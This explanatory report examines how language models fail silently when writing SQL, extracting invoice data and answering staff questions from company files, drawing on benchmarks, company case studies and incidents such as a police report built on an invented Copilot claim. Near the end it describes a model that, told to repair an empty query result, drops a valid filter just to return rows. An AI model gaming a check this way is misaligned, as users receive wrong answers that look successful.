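# Reliability of Language Models in Business Data Work: Database Queries, Document Extraction and Copilot Answers

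## What these systems do and what counts as a failure

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a written request. Companies connect these models to their own records for three common tasks: turning a question in ordinary language into a database query, copying values from documents into business software, and answering staff questions from internal files. The person who asked gets a number, a filled-in form or a company rule within seconds, but often has no easy way to tell whether it is right.

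A small furniture wholesaler can illustrate all three tasks. Its manager wants to know total sales, a clerk needs to enter a supplier's invoice, and an employee planning a trip wants to know how much the company pays for a hotel.

### The manager's question

The wholesaler keeps its sales in a relational database, which is a collection of tables. A table is like a sheet in a spreadsheet, where each column holds one kind of information and each row describes one thing, such as an order. The orders table has two rows.

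| order_id | value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |

A second table lists the items in each order, one line per item.

| order_id | item |
|---|---|
| 1 | desk |
| 1 | lamp |
| 2 | chair |

Order 1 is worth 100 and has two item lines. Order 2 is worth 50 and has one. Total sales are 150. Showing items and order values together requires a join, which combines rows from two tables wherever they share a value, here the order number. The joined table has three rows, and the 100 for order 1 appears in two of them.

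| order_id | value | item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | desk |
| 1 | 100 | lamp |
| 2 | 50 | chair |

Relational databases use a query language called SQL. Text-to-SQL is the task of translating an ordinary question into SQL. Given "What are our total sales?", the system has to produce something like `SELECT SUM(value) FROM orders`.

Microsoft describes the steps in between in its documentation for the Fabric data agent, a commercial product of this kind. The software first checks the question against security rules and the manager's permissions. It then reads the parts of the database schema (the list of tables and columns and how they connect) that the manager may see, and picks the data source that looks most relevant. It rephrases the question, generates a query, validates and runs it, and turns the result into a readable reply, in this example "total sales are 150".

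Microsoft describes the validation step as a check that the query is correctly formed and complies with the product's security and responsible-use rules. A query can pass this check and still add up the wrong column. The last step can lose information, because the agent shows at most 25 rows and 25 columns. Microsoft warns that follow-up questions may draw on this shortened list, so a manager who asks for all of this year's orders and then for their sum could get the sum of only 25 orders.

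Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. The usual score is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the reference query. The reference query is the SQL that the benchmark's creators supply as the correct answer, though it is sometimes wrong.

### The clerk's invoice

In document extraction, a clerk uploads a PDF, and the system receives it with an output schema, a list of the fields it must fill. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, describe the task as a function that takes a document and a schema and returns structured data and evidence. Their company sells one of the products they tested, but the definition applies to all such systems. Each field in the schema has a name, a type such as text or number, and a plain-language description of what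 belongs there. The same schema works for every supplier's invoices, however different they look.

The structured data usually comes as JSON, a plain-text format that pairs field names with values so that other programs can read them:

```
{
  "supplier": "Harbour Timber",
  "invoice_date": "2026-11-03",
  "total": 480.00,
  "purchase_order": null
}
```

The software reads the pages, which may be scans, and the model fills in the fields, using `null` for any field that the invoice leaves blank. A validator then checks the form of the result, such as whether every required field is present and whether the total is a number. The evidence is the page and the box on that page from which the system took each value, so the clerk can check an entry without searching the whole document. The record then goes into the accounting system.

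Two of the things that can go wrong here pull in opposite directions. An omission leaves out a value that the document contains, and an invented value fills a field for which the document contains nothing. Precision and recall separate them. Precision is the share of the returned values that are right, and recall is the share of the values in the document that the system returned correctly. Suppose an invoice holds ten values and the system returns eight, six of them right. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 combines the two into one number:

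F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for this invoice is about 0.67. The formula pulls the score toward the lower of precision and recall. A system that stops halfway down a long list, but reads every line up to that point correctly, has perfect precision and a recall of 0.50. Its F1 is also about 0.67, while a plain average would be 0.75.

### The employee's travel question

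The third system is a copilot, a language model assistant that is built into business software and can access company data. For example, an employee types "How much can I spend on a hotel?" and gets an answer that the limit is 140 euros a night, with a link to the travel policy.

Most such answers rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step, called retrieval, fetches passages for the model to use. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) summarises the standard design. Software splits the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model then writes an answer from those passages.

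Microsoft describes four steps in a training page on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot receives the prompt from an application such as Word. It adds relevant material that the user already has permission to open, a step Microsoft calls grounding, and sends both to the model. It then runs the response through further grounding and through security and compliance checks. Finally, it returns the text to the application, where the user can review it.

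Ahmed contrasts this with the manager's case. A passage somewhere in the files contains the hotel limit, but no document contains total sales, so the database has to compute them. The employee can check her answer by reading the policy in her own language, while the manager would have to read SQL, which Ahmed notes most users cannot interpret.

### How widely companies use copilots

Some of the most detailed figures on workplace copilots come from Microsoft, which sells its own copilot. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied logs of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. They report that millions of people in more than a million companies use Microsoft 365 Copilot every week. They work for Microsoft and interpret low use in some areas as room for growth.

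The main sample holds 175,274 prompts from the week of 16 to 22 February 2026, one picked at random from each sampled conversation. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted each prompt by purpose, with three other prompts from the conversation as context. No person read the raw text. The sample leaves out educational institutions, data that fall under Microsoft's EU storage rules, and functions that work directly inside a document or inbox, such as email thread summaries in Outlook.

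Counts and colleagues estimated that 82 to 89 percent of use was for work. Requests for information and requests to improve existing text made up almost 60 percent of prompts. Roughly a third of the information requests concerned the user's own company, as in the travel-policy case. Data analysis, including work on Excel sheets, accounted for only 1.5 percent. That figure is a poor guide to how much companies use text-to-SQL or invoice extraction, since tools like the Fabric data agent are separate products and invoice extraction doesn't need a chat window.

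Shares of prompts do not measure how many employees use an assistant or how often its answers were right. Counts and colleagues cite a 2025 Gallup poll in which 40 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 19 percent weekly and 8 percent daily. The poll covers all kinds of AI, and use has probably grown since.

### Visible failures and silent errors

All three systems can fail visibly. The database may reject a query that names a nonexistent column, the extraction software may return text that is not valid JSON, or the copilot may decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. These failures delay users, but users know to try again or ask a colleague. A silent error is a wrong result that looks right and produces no error message.

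For text-to-SQL, *TAHOE* (2026) distinguishes syntax errors, which the database engine rejects, from semantic errors, where the query runs but returns incorrect data. In one of its examples of a semantic error, the query returns a single row although the user wanted ties included. To catch such errors, someone needs a known correct answer or has to check the result by hand.

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) reports a New York University user study in which 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL were each given twelve questions. Ten used a commercial text-to-SQL tool, which ran on GPT-4o (an OpenAI model since superseded) in spring 2025, and the other ten wrote their SQL by hand. The tool's users were faster, but 65 of their 120 answers were wrong. In 34 of those 65 cases, the query ran without error and returned a plausible result. Most of the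 others failed visibly, with 11 execution errors, 5 empty results and 11 timeouts. The timeouts all occurred in one participant's session, and without that session, plausible results account for 34 of the 54 wrong answers.

People who wrote their own queries made 43 mistakes, 26 of them silent in the same way, so the problem predates language models. But people who write a query choose every table and condition in it, while users of the tool have to work out those choices from finished code. One of the questions was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten tool users submitted a query that matched any name containing "Adam", including Douglas Adams. It returned 39 instead of 21, and nothing about 39 looks wrong. These participants could at least read the query on the screen, and each task came with a hint about the right columns, whereas a manager who knows no SQL has only the answer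 to go on.

In document extraction, a wrong value can seem more credible because it has passed validation. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including their own company's product, on filling JSON records from supplied text. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, scored 99.3 percent on producing valid JSON that fitted the schema and 79.8 percent on getting the values exactly right. Part of the gap comes from strict marking, which counts "United States" as an error where the answer key has "American". Newer systems do better on other material. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured an F1 of 95.6 percent for their own product on business documents and 93.6 percent for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5. Even at that level, some valid records will contain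 wrong values.

An unrelated benchmark from the company Contextual AI, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), shows both kinds of failure. On a financial reporting schema with 369 fields, none of the leading models tested produced any valid output, which is easy to notice. In another domain, 90 percent of the output was valid but only 12.5 percent passed. This second kind of failure is more dangerous in an accounting system because it is harder to notice.

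A silent error from a copilot reached an official document in Britain. In October 2025, a West Midlands Police report for the group that advises on safety at football matches stated that Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that one interviewee told the police inspectorate the claim came from a Microsoft Copilot search. The chief constable had denied any use of AI but, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, later admitted it in a letter to MPs.

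That headline also blames the error for the decision to ban the club's fans, which overstates its role. The group first advised the ban on 16 October, eight days before the report, after a briefing that did not mention the false match. However, Cooke thinks the report's inaccuracies were already in the commanders' minds by then. The group also planned to reconsider the ban based on the report, which the most senior level of the force had approved with the invented match in it.

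A link to the source helps users only if they follow it. In 2022 a customer read in a chatbot answer on Air Canada's website that reduced bereavement fares could be claimed after travelling. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Rivers (2024), who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for a Canadian tribunal, found that the customer had reasonably relied on the chatbot and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 dollars. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it was, so the case is weak evidence about language models, but a copilot that cites its sources can fail in the same way.

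Microsoft warns on its help page *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* that Copilot can give outdated answers from an earlier version of a file, and advises users to review the sources before acting on an answer. Few people seem to check the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that, among the general public, 1 percent of visits to Google pages with an AI-written overview led to a click on a source the overview cited. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of AI chat systems, found that participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time on every system, and that satisfaction stayed high even where the references were less accurate.

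There is less evidence from workplaces. Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, surveyed 25 employees of a technology company about an AI search tool for personnel documents, and 13 said they never or rarely clicked on the sources. The sample is far too small to generalise from. In interviews at the same company, employees also said they came to trust the tool by checking sources or asking a colleague.

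## Finding the right tables and business definitions

The furniture wholesaler has two tables, so a language model can read its whole database schema before writing a query. Larger companies have far more. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the authors' employer, LinkedIn, whose data store holds millions of tables. *QueryGPT* (Khune, Busch and Johnson, 2024) reports that the description of one large table at Uber could take up 40,000 to 60,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest model available to the team at first accepted 32,000.

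Newer models accept much more text, but none can read millions of table descriptions for every question. Software therefore selects a small part of the schema, and the model writes its query from that part. If the selection leaves out the right table, the model may use a similar one, and the result can look normal.

### How the system chooses what the model sees

*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from private data warehouses, which are databases that collect an organisation's records for analysis. One of its questions, about university departments and the rooms in the "Stata building", shows what the software has to find.

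The first step is a search for tables. The software keeps a short text for each table, with its name, its columns and a description if anyone has written one. It compares the question with these texts by shared words and by closeness of meaning, using the same lists of numbers that RAG uses for passages. Rao and Gopinath (2026), in *NIFT-SQL*, who work for the software company SAP, combine the two comparisons like this:

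score = 0.6 × closeness of meaning + 0.4 × word match

Many systems then use a second model to re-rank the best candidates and keep only a few.

Next, the system matches words in the question to columns. Rooms are in the table `FCLT_ROOMS`, and its column `FCLT_BUILDING_KEY` identifies the building. The query also has to join the rooms to the courses taught in them. The matching column in the course table is `MEET_PLACE`, but the database doesn't declare any link between the two tables.

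The building column contains keys instead of names, so the system also has to look up the building's key. A separate table, `BUILDINGS`, lists the Ray and Maria Stata Center under the key 32, and the query needs the condition `FCLT_BUILDING_KEY = 32`. Because the finished query does not use `BUILDINGS`, a search that fetches only the tables in that query would miss the one needed to find the key.

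Researchers call this matching of words to tables, columns and values "schema linking". Many company systems also fetch past queries, glossaries and other documents, which can contain rules missing from the schema.

### Where each step fails

A query needs all of its tables, so a search that finds most of them is not enough. If a search has a 90 percent chance of finding each needed table, independently of the others, it finds all four tables for a four-table question 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). The average query in the BEAVER collection that Rao and Gopinath used needs 4.4 tables out of 463. Their ordinary search placed every needed table among its top 15 results for 30.4 percent of the test questions.

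Part of the trouble is that column names such as `fclt_org_dlc_key` follow one organisation's habits, and a general search model was not trained on them. Rao and Gopinath trained their search on example questions from the same databases, which raised the share to 69.2 percent. The gain depends on having examples that resemble real use. When they trained only on artificial questions from a newer BEAVER release and tested on real ones, a simpler trained search did better than their full system at the same 15-table limit.

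Duplicate and retired tables cause a different problem. LinkedIn regularly retires tables, and many of its current tables overlap. A retired table can have the same columns as its replacement, so its description matches the question just as well. The software needs other information to tell them apart. LinkedIn's software records whether a table is deprecated, whether its owners recommend it and how often people use it.

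A model can also invent a value that isn't in the database. Uber's tool sometimes filtered trips by the status "Finished" when the database used "Completed". These queries ran but returned no rows, which a user might notice. A query that counted trips with the same filter would return zero, which a user could mistake for the real count. LinkedIn's system checks whether the tables and columns in a query exist, but its developers left checking the values to future work.

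Past queries can help with all of this because they show which tables people use and how they join them. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system that learns a database's structure from its query logs. On BEAVER, 95.7 percent of the system's queries ran, against 60.8 percent with ordinary retrieval. The content of the queries improved less. Language models used as judges rated the new system's queries better in 45.5 percent of cases and the ordinary system's better in 34.0 percent, but they more often rated the ordinary system's joins better.

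### Definitions that exist only in documents

Suppose the wholesaler counts a sale in the month of delivery but records that rule only in its finance handbook, where a search of the database won't find it. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with 1,066 questions from the logs of a single enterprise. The questions cover areas such as finance, treasury and human resources, and 96 percent need knowledge that neither the question nor the schema contains. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model is among those tested.

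Experts wrote a reference query for each question and noted the business rules behind it in a few short passages, called evidence. They also built a longer document from the evidence and other business material. Liao and colleagues then tested eight systems in three settings. The systems received only the question and the schema in the first setting, the long document as well in the second, and the short evidence instead of the long document in the third. Seven of the systems were models that answered in one attempt. The eighth was Claude Code, a coding agent that can run a query and revise it, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code had the best average in every setting. The researchers also compared it with human experts on a sample of 212 questions.

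| Given with the schema | Best system, all questions | Claude Code, sample | Experts, sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 6.8% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Question and long document | 15.9% | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| Question and short evidence | 21.4% | 20.3% | 84.0% |

The first row shows that even people who write SQL for a living can infer little from the schema alone. The long document more than doubled the best system's score. Replacing it with the evidence added another 5.5 points, roughly what the system lost by having to find the rule itself. The documents averaged only 3,600 to 5,300 tokens, or a few pages of text, depending on the business area.

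Failing to find the rule explains only a small part of the failures, though. Given the evidence, experts answered 84 percent of the sample correctly and Claude Code about 20 percent. The evidence was enough to answer most of the questions, but the agent usually could not turn it into the right query.

Scores also varied widely between business areas. With evidence, the eight systems averaged 30.4 percent on human resources questions, where most reference queries are short, and almost zero on finance. Liao and colleagues sorted 982 wrong answers from one model, Qwen 3.6 Max, by their main error. In 54.6 percent, the query had a wrong filter, such as a missing condition, and in 14.4 percent it covered the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or department. Queries with errors like these usually still run.

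These results all come from one enterprise and from questions translated from Chinese, and newer models have appeared since. The 15.9 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the accuracy other companies should expect.

### Scores on private data warehouses

EntSQL has only 35 tables, spread over 15 groups of databases, so choosing a table is a small part of the task. Choosing is harder in BEAVER, which has 812 tables from three organisations. Only 254 of its 9,128 questions come from real query logs and reports. Its creators assembled the rest from patterns in the real questions and had experts check the results.

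The best result in the current release is 11.4 percent, from ReFoRCE running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. ReFoRCE is an agent that explores columns and votes among several candidate queries. With GPT-5.2 it reached 10.8 percent, which Rao and Gopinath still cited as the state of the art in November 2026. Both models are out of date, so the newest ones may well score higher.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the difficulty comes from schema linking, by giving ReFoRCE the correct tables, columns and joins. Its average accuracy across seven models doubled from 9.5 to 18.9 percent, but about four in five answers were still wrong. Adding the relevant stored values and a breakdown of the question into steps raised accuracy to 25.9 percent.

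Much of the remaining difficulty comes from the length of the queries. *EGREFINE* (2026) reports a median reference query of 3,312 characters in BEAVER, against 100 to 200 in two common benchmarks. The methods it tested solved only a few queries, all shorter than 400 characters. Even on BEAVER's simpler questions, which need knowledge of the organisation but only a short query, ReFoRCE averaged only 32.0 percent. That score is probably a better guide to everyday questions than the headline score.

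Two other results from 2026 are no better. *Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Akbaş, Nehrozoğlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods with a smaller open model on 621 BEAVER questions. The methods scored between 3.7 and 5.0 percent, or 9.0 to 12.7 percent when given the correct tables, columns and joins. *Beyond the Harness* (Gwimm and Eisenach of Amazon, 2026) reports a score of 9.0 percent on 300 questions after adding summaries of past queries. The comparable baseline scored 6.3 percent, and the difference could be chance.

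### Three company systems

LinkedIn's system groups tables by who uses them and starts with the groups that fit the user's job. It retrieves 20 tables, has a language model rank them, and passes the top seven to the model that writes the query. The database engine then checks the query without running it, and the system makes up to two rounds of repairs.

Chen and colleagues at LinkedIn tested the parts on 133 internal questions in an ablation, an experiment that removes components to see how much each contributes. GPT-4o, an older model, both wrote the queries and rated them from 1 to 5. The table starts with the simplest version and adds one source of information per row.

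| Information available | Needed tables found | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Table schemas only | 45% | 9% |
| + groups of tables by user | 56% | 11% |
| + descriptions and other labels | 60% | 24% |
| + example queries | 76% | 49% |
| + staff notes and company jargon | 77% | 42% |
| + table popularity and common joins | 78% | 48% |

Example queries helped most, and the staff notes seem to have made the results worse. The LinkedIn team suspects the system was adding notes irrelevant to the question. They ran each version only once, so a difference of a few points means little.

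A second ablation kept all the information but removed the ranking and repair steps. The share of queries that passed the engine's check fell from 96 to 66 percent, but the share rated 4 or 5 fell only from 48 to 46 percent, so the repairs were mostly removing failures that the check would have caught.

Experts later reviewed 124 answers from the live system and gave 53 percent a 4 or 5. The rubric allows a 4 for a query with an incorrect date filter, on the grounds that a non-expert can easily fix it. That may be reasonable at LinkedIn, where users see the query in an SQL editor, but a manager who sees only the total would not see the error. Wrong filters were the most common fault, found in 24 percent of answers, while only 4 percent had a wrong join.

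Table descriptions and example queries together made the biggest difference in a test at Intel. In *Prompting Strategies for Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, Bouattour, Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, another older model, on 30 questions about 25 tables of data that users' computers send to the company. The model answered 43.3 percent correctly when it was given exactly the right tables and no other information. Adding descriptions of the tables and columns raised accuracy to 56.7 percent, and adding example queries as well raised it to 83.3 percent. With a further check for malformed queries, it reached 90.0 percent.

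Those figures come from tests in which the model was given the correct tables. When a search supplied ten tables, the best version scored 73.3 percent, and example queries on their own no longer helped. When the model received all 25 tables without descriptions, it scored 36.7 percent. The test had 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points and small differences could easily be chance. With descriptions alone, the model even answered two more questions correctly using the searched tables than using the correct ones.

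Intel's system showed the model the same examples every time, while LinkedIn's system chose past queries that resembled the question. That probably explains why examples helped much more at LinkedIn, where they also pointed to tables that the search had missed.

Uber's QueryGPT involves the user earlier, when it chooses the tables. One model call assigns the question to a business area, such as trips or advertising, that has its own curated tables and sample queries. A second call proposes tables, which the user can accept or change before a third call removes irrelevant columns. A user who knows the tables can catch a wrong one before it leads to a plausible but wrong number. Khune and colleagues added this check after users complained that the system chose the wrong tables.

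Their post gives no overall accuracy figure. It reports about 300 daily users during a limited release, and 78 percent said the tool saved them time. The tool was still inventing tables and columns in September 2024.

### Writing the definitions down first

A semantic layer reduces the work the model has to do. People define the company's metrics once, as well as the categories they can be broken down by and how the tables connect. For the wholesaler, they might define "active customers" as customers with an order in the past 90 days, and allow a breakdown by region. When the manager asks how many active customers there are in the north, the model only has to pick the metric "active customers" and the region "north". Ordinary software then builds the SQL, and the same choices always produce the same SQL.

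This is also why the software returns an error in some cases instead of a wrong answer. If the manager asks for active customers by salesperson and nobody has defined that breakdown, the software can't build a query. A text-to-SQL model would probably look for a salesperson column and might join it wrongly.

*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) compares the two approaches on 11 questions about an insurance database, each run 20 times. The comparison comes from dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. The layer could not express three of the questions because they needed joins across too many tables. The table gives the share of correct answers.

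| Questions | SQL, Sonnet 4.6 | SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | Layer, Sonnet 4.6 | Layer, GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 the layer could express | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 it could not | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All 11 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| All 11, after adding three prepared tables | 90.0% | 84.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

The post opens with the result in the last row. To get that result, Ganz and Perigaud asked a language model for the fewest extra tables that would let the layer answer all 11 questions. They were preparing the layer for questions they already knew, which a company can't do for questions its staff haven't asked yet. Their separate comparison of 16 combinations of model and reasoning effort left out the three questions the layer could not express. Running each question 20 times shows how consistent the answers are, but the test covers only 11 questions.

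Other choices in the test put the layer at a disadvantage. Ganz and Perigaud gave the text-to-SQL models the complete schema, so the models did not have to search for tables. The scoring also treated an error message the same as a wrong number, although an error message does much less harm in a board report.

The layer guarantees only that the SQL matches the chosen metric. The model can still choose the wrong metric, so Ganz and Perigaud go too far when they write that the layer "never silently returns wrong data". Four of Sonnet 4.6's 220 final answers were incorrect, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 87 percent on the questions the layer could express.

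Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports 220 correct answers out of 220 for a competitor, the software company Bodo. Bodo's system worked out most of the definitions automatically from the schema and the data. Two vendors have now completed the 11-question test without a mistake, so it is too easy to show which product is better.

Definitions can help even without software to enforce them. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau, 2026) tested three models on 100 retail questions, with and without a document of business rules of about 4 kilobytes. The document raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points, according to figures in *semantic-layer-benchmark*, published by Cube, another company that sells semantic layers. The model still writes the SQL itself in this design, so a missing definition won't necessarily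 produce an error message.

### The cost of keeping definitions

All of these improvements depend on information that someone has to prepare. Intel already had a detailed data dictionary, Uber's staff grouped tables and sample queries into 12 business areas, and LinkedIn refreshes most of its table information every week. Past queries can supply some of this information. On a set of Amazon's internal queries, Gwimm and Eisenach had a language model turn old SQL into a reference card for each table. With these cards, the share of needed tables that Claude Sonnet 4.6 found rose from 71.4 to 80.5 percent, and execution accuracy on 102 queries rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent. But old queries also reflect old practices, and they can't include rules introduced after they were written.

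An outdated definition is a particular risk in a semantic layer because every report that uses it will be wrong in the same way. If the wholesaler changes its definition of "active" from 90 days to 60 and nobody updates the layer, the reports will still match each other, so nobody will have a reason to check them.

The semantic layer cannot answer questions outside its definitions, which initially included three of the 11 questions in the dbt comparison. Ganz and Perigaud recommend using the layer where accuracy matters and falling back on text-to-SQL for exploratory questions it does not cover. This fallback brings back the silent errors the layer was meant to prevent, so the manager needs to see which method produced the number.

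## Queries that run and return the wrong number

Even when given the correct tables, columns and joins, ReFoRCE got about four in five BEAVER questions wrong. The remaining mistakes are in the logic of the SQL. Most of them produce no error message, because a database engine checks only whether it can run a query, not whether the result answers the manager's question.

### The common errors

Suppose the wholesaler's database also records customers, discounts and the time of each order. The table gives one example of each common error.

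| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter | `WHERE status = 'paid'`, for a question about all orders | Leaves out unpaid orders |
| Wrong join | `JOIN customers ON orders.delivered_to = customers.id` | Credits the sale to whoever received the goods instead of whoever paid |
| Wrong grouping | `GROUP BY customer_name` | Merges two customers with the same name |
| Wrong aggregate | `COUNT(order_id)` on the items table | Counts item lines instead of orders |
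| Missing values | `WHERE discount <> 10` | Leaves out orders with no recorded discount |
| Date boundary | `WHERE order_time <= '2026-11-30'` | Leaves out nearly all orders from 30 November |
| Lost rows | `FROM customers JOIN orders ...` | Leaves out customers who have never ordered |
| Duplicated rows | `FROM orders JOIN items ...` | Repeats each order once per item |

The date example fails because the database reads a bare date as midnight at the start of that day. The discount example fails because SQL treats a missing value, called NULL, as unknown. Whether an unknown discount differs from 10 is also unknown, and `WHERE` keeps only the rows for which the condition is true. Missing values also affect averages. If two orders have discounts of 10 and 20 and a third has none recorded, `AVG(discount)` returns 15, but the right answer is 10 if the blank means "no discount".

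None of these queries correctly answers the manager's question. Ambiguous questions, such as one where "November sales" could mean either orders or deliveries, are a separate problem.

### Counting an order twice

The manager now asks for total sales and the number of items sold. The answer needs both of the original tables, so a model might write this query:

```
SELECT SUM(orders.value), COUNT(items.item)
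FROM orders JOIN items ON orders.order_id = items.order_id
```

The join correctly matches each item to its order, but it repeats the 100 for order 1, which has two items. The query therefore returns sales of 100 + 100 + 50 = 250 instead of 150. It also returns the correct item count, three, which makes the wrong total easier to believe.

The tempting repair `SUM(DISTINCT orders.value)` gives the correct total here only because the two orders have different values. It adds each different value once, so 100 and 50 give 150. If order 2 were also worth 100, true sales would be 200, but the original query would return 300. The repaired query would return 100, because `DISTINCT` compares the values and ignores the order numbers.

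A reliable query adds up each table separately:

```
SELECT (SELECT SUM(value) FROM orders),
       (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM items)
```

The correct query returns 150 and 3, and it stays correct when orders have equal values. The faulty query would also return the right numbers if every order had exactly one item, so a test on such data would not reveal the mistake.

### Checking the query

Some text-to-SQL systems look for mistakes before they return an answer. *DeepEye-SQL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes several candidate queries for each question and passes each one through a chain of checkers, which are ordinary programs. When a checker finds a problem, it gives the language model a specific instruction, and the model rewrites the query before the next checker runs.

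| Stage | What the checkers look for |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Misspelled keywords and anything else that makes the database return an error |
| Logic | Unusual join conditions, conflicts between sorting and row limits, invalid date functions |
| Quality | Unnamed columns (`SELECT *`), missing values in a column used for sorting, slow searches for a maximum, empty results |

Li and colleagues measured the chain's contribution on the development set of BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. Using an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the full system answered 73.5 percent of the 1,534 questions correctly, compared with 71.4 percent without the chain, a difference of about 32 questions.

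The checkers look for suspicious patterns, but the join in the wholesaler's query matches order numbers in the usual way, so the chain would probably not catch the incorrect 250. One rule can also introduce an error. To save time, it replaces a search for the highest value with a sorted list cut off after the first row. If two customers tie for the highest sales, the rewritten query returns only one of them, while the original returns both.

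Li and colleagues also sorted the full system's remaining failures by cause.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong columns or join paths | 126 |
| Wrong aggregates or calculations | 75 |
| Wrong filters or presentation of the result | 67 |
| Wrong stored values or formats | 17 |
| Faulty reference query or ambiguous question | 122 |

In EntSQL, wrong filters were the main error in over half of the wrong answers examined, probably because EntSQL's filters depend on one company's business rules.

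### Checking the result

*Modular SQL* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) presents ModularSQL, a tool that examines what a query returns. Zhou and Lin built it because BIRD's official scoring program removes repeated rows before comparing a result with the reference result, so a customer list that names everyone five times can count as correct. They call this gap the multiplicity blind spot. When they ran DeepEye-SQL themselves, its accuracy was 72.06 percent under the official rule and 65.86 percent when scoring took repeated rows into account. DeepEye-SQL's own checkers had therefore missed many of these repeats.

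ModularSQL runs the query that a system has chosen and flags it in three cases: the database reports an error, the result is empty, or at least 80 percent of the rows are repeats. It calculates the share of repeats like this:

duplication ratio = (rows − distinct rows) / rows

A list of 100 rows with only 20 different ones has a duplicate ratio of 0.80, so ModularSQL flags it. A language model then chooses among the other candidate queries. If the ratio is still 0.80 or more, ModularSQL adds `DISTINCT` to the query, unless the query limits the number of rows. Another rule removes a `DISTINCT` that seems unnecessary.

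These steps raised DeepEye-SQL's accuracy, with repeated rows counted, from 65.86 to 67.75 percent, a net gain of 29 queries out of 1,532. The extra model calls cost less than one cent in total. But adding `DISTINCT` can delete rows that only look like repeats, such as two customers who share a name. Across the three systems Zhou and Lin tested, this rule corrected 60 queries and broke 20.

In the next table, precision is the share of flagged queries that were wrong. Recall is the share of wrong queries that ModularSQL flagged, counting only those that BIRD accepts because it ignores repeated rows. The last column, calculated from the published counts and scores, covers wrong queries of every kind.

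| System and model | Precision | Recall | Share of all wrong queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEye-SQL, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.844 | 0.379 | 12% |
| DAIL-SQL, GPT-4 | 0.945 | 0.425 | 32% |
| BIRD's baseline, GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.991 | 0.346 | 53% |

The checks catch the fewest mistakes in the most accurate system, DeepEye-SQL. ModularSQL flagged 555 queries from GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, and 514 of them had failed with an error or returned nothing. DeepEye-SQL produced only seven queries that failed or returned nothing, so most of its mistakes were in results that looked normal.

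The checks would also miss the wholesaler's 250. The sum reduces the three joined rows to one, and a single row can't contain repeats, so the duplication ratio is 0. Even a plain list of the joined order numbers and values has only one repeat in three rows, a ratio of 0.33. A wrong filter or date boundary usually doesn't affect the ratio. Zhou and Lin acknowledge that their checks can't detect errors in results that look normal, and that their repair rules don't cover sums, grouping or the structure of joins.

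### Letting the model repair its own query

A common remedy is to have the model review its own queries. In self-debugging, the software runs the query and shows the model the outcome, such as an error message. In self-correction, the model rereads the query and looks for mistakes without outside information.

Self-debugging helps with queries that fail to run. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026) describes a simple repair loop that starts when a query has a syntax error or returns nothing, and stops once the query runs successfully. A query that runs but returns the wrong number would never enter this loop. *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which only 3 percent of wrong queries caused an execution error. LinkedIn's ablation of its repair steps was consistent with this.

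Treating an empty result as a failure can also lead to wrong answers. *SafeQL* (2026) notes that many benchmarks do this, although the database reports no error. In a company, an empty result is sometimes correct. If no customer returned a desk in November, the list should be empty, but a model told to repair the query might drop the November filter to get some rows.

Self-correction can fix silent errors, but only if the model recognises which queries are wrong. Hong and colleagues found that models often change a query that was already right when told to correct it. In their experiments, the errors this introduced cancelled out much of the benefit of self-correction.

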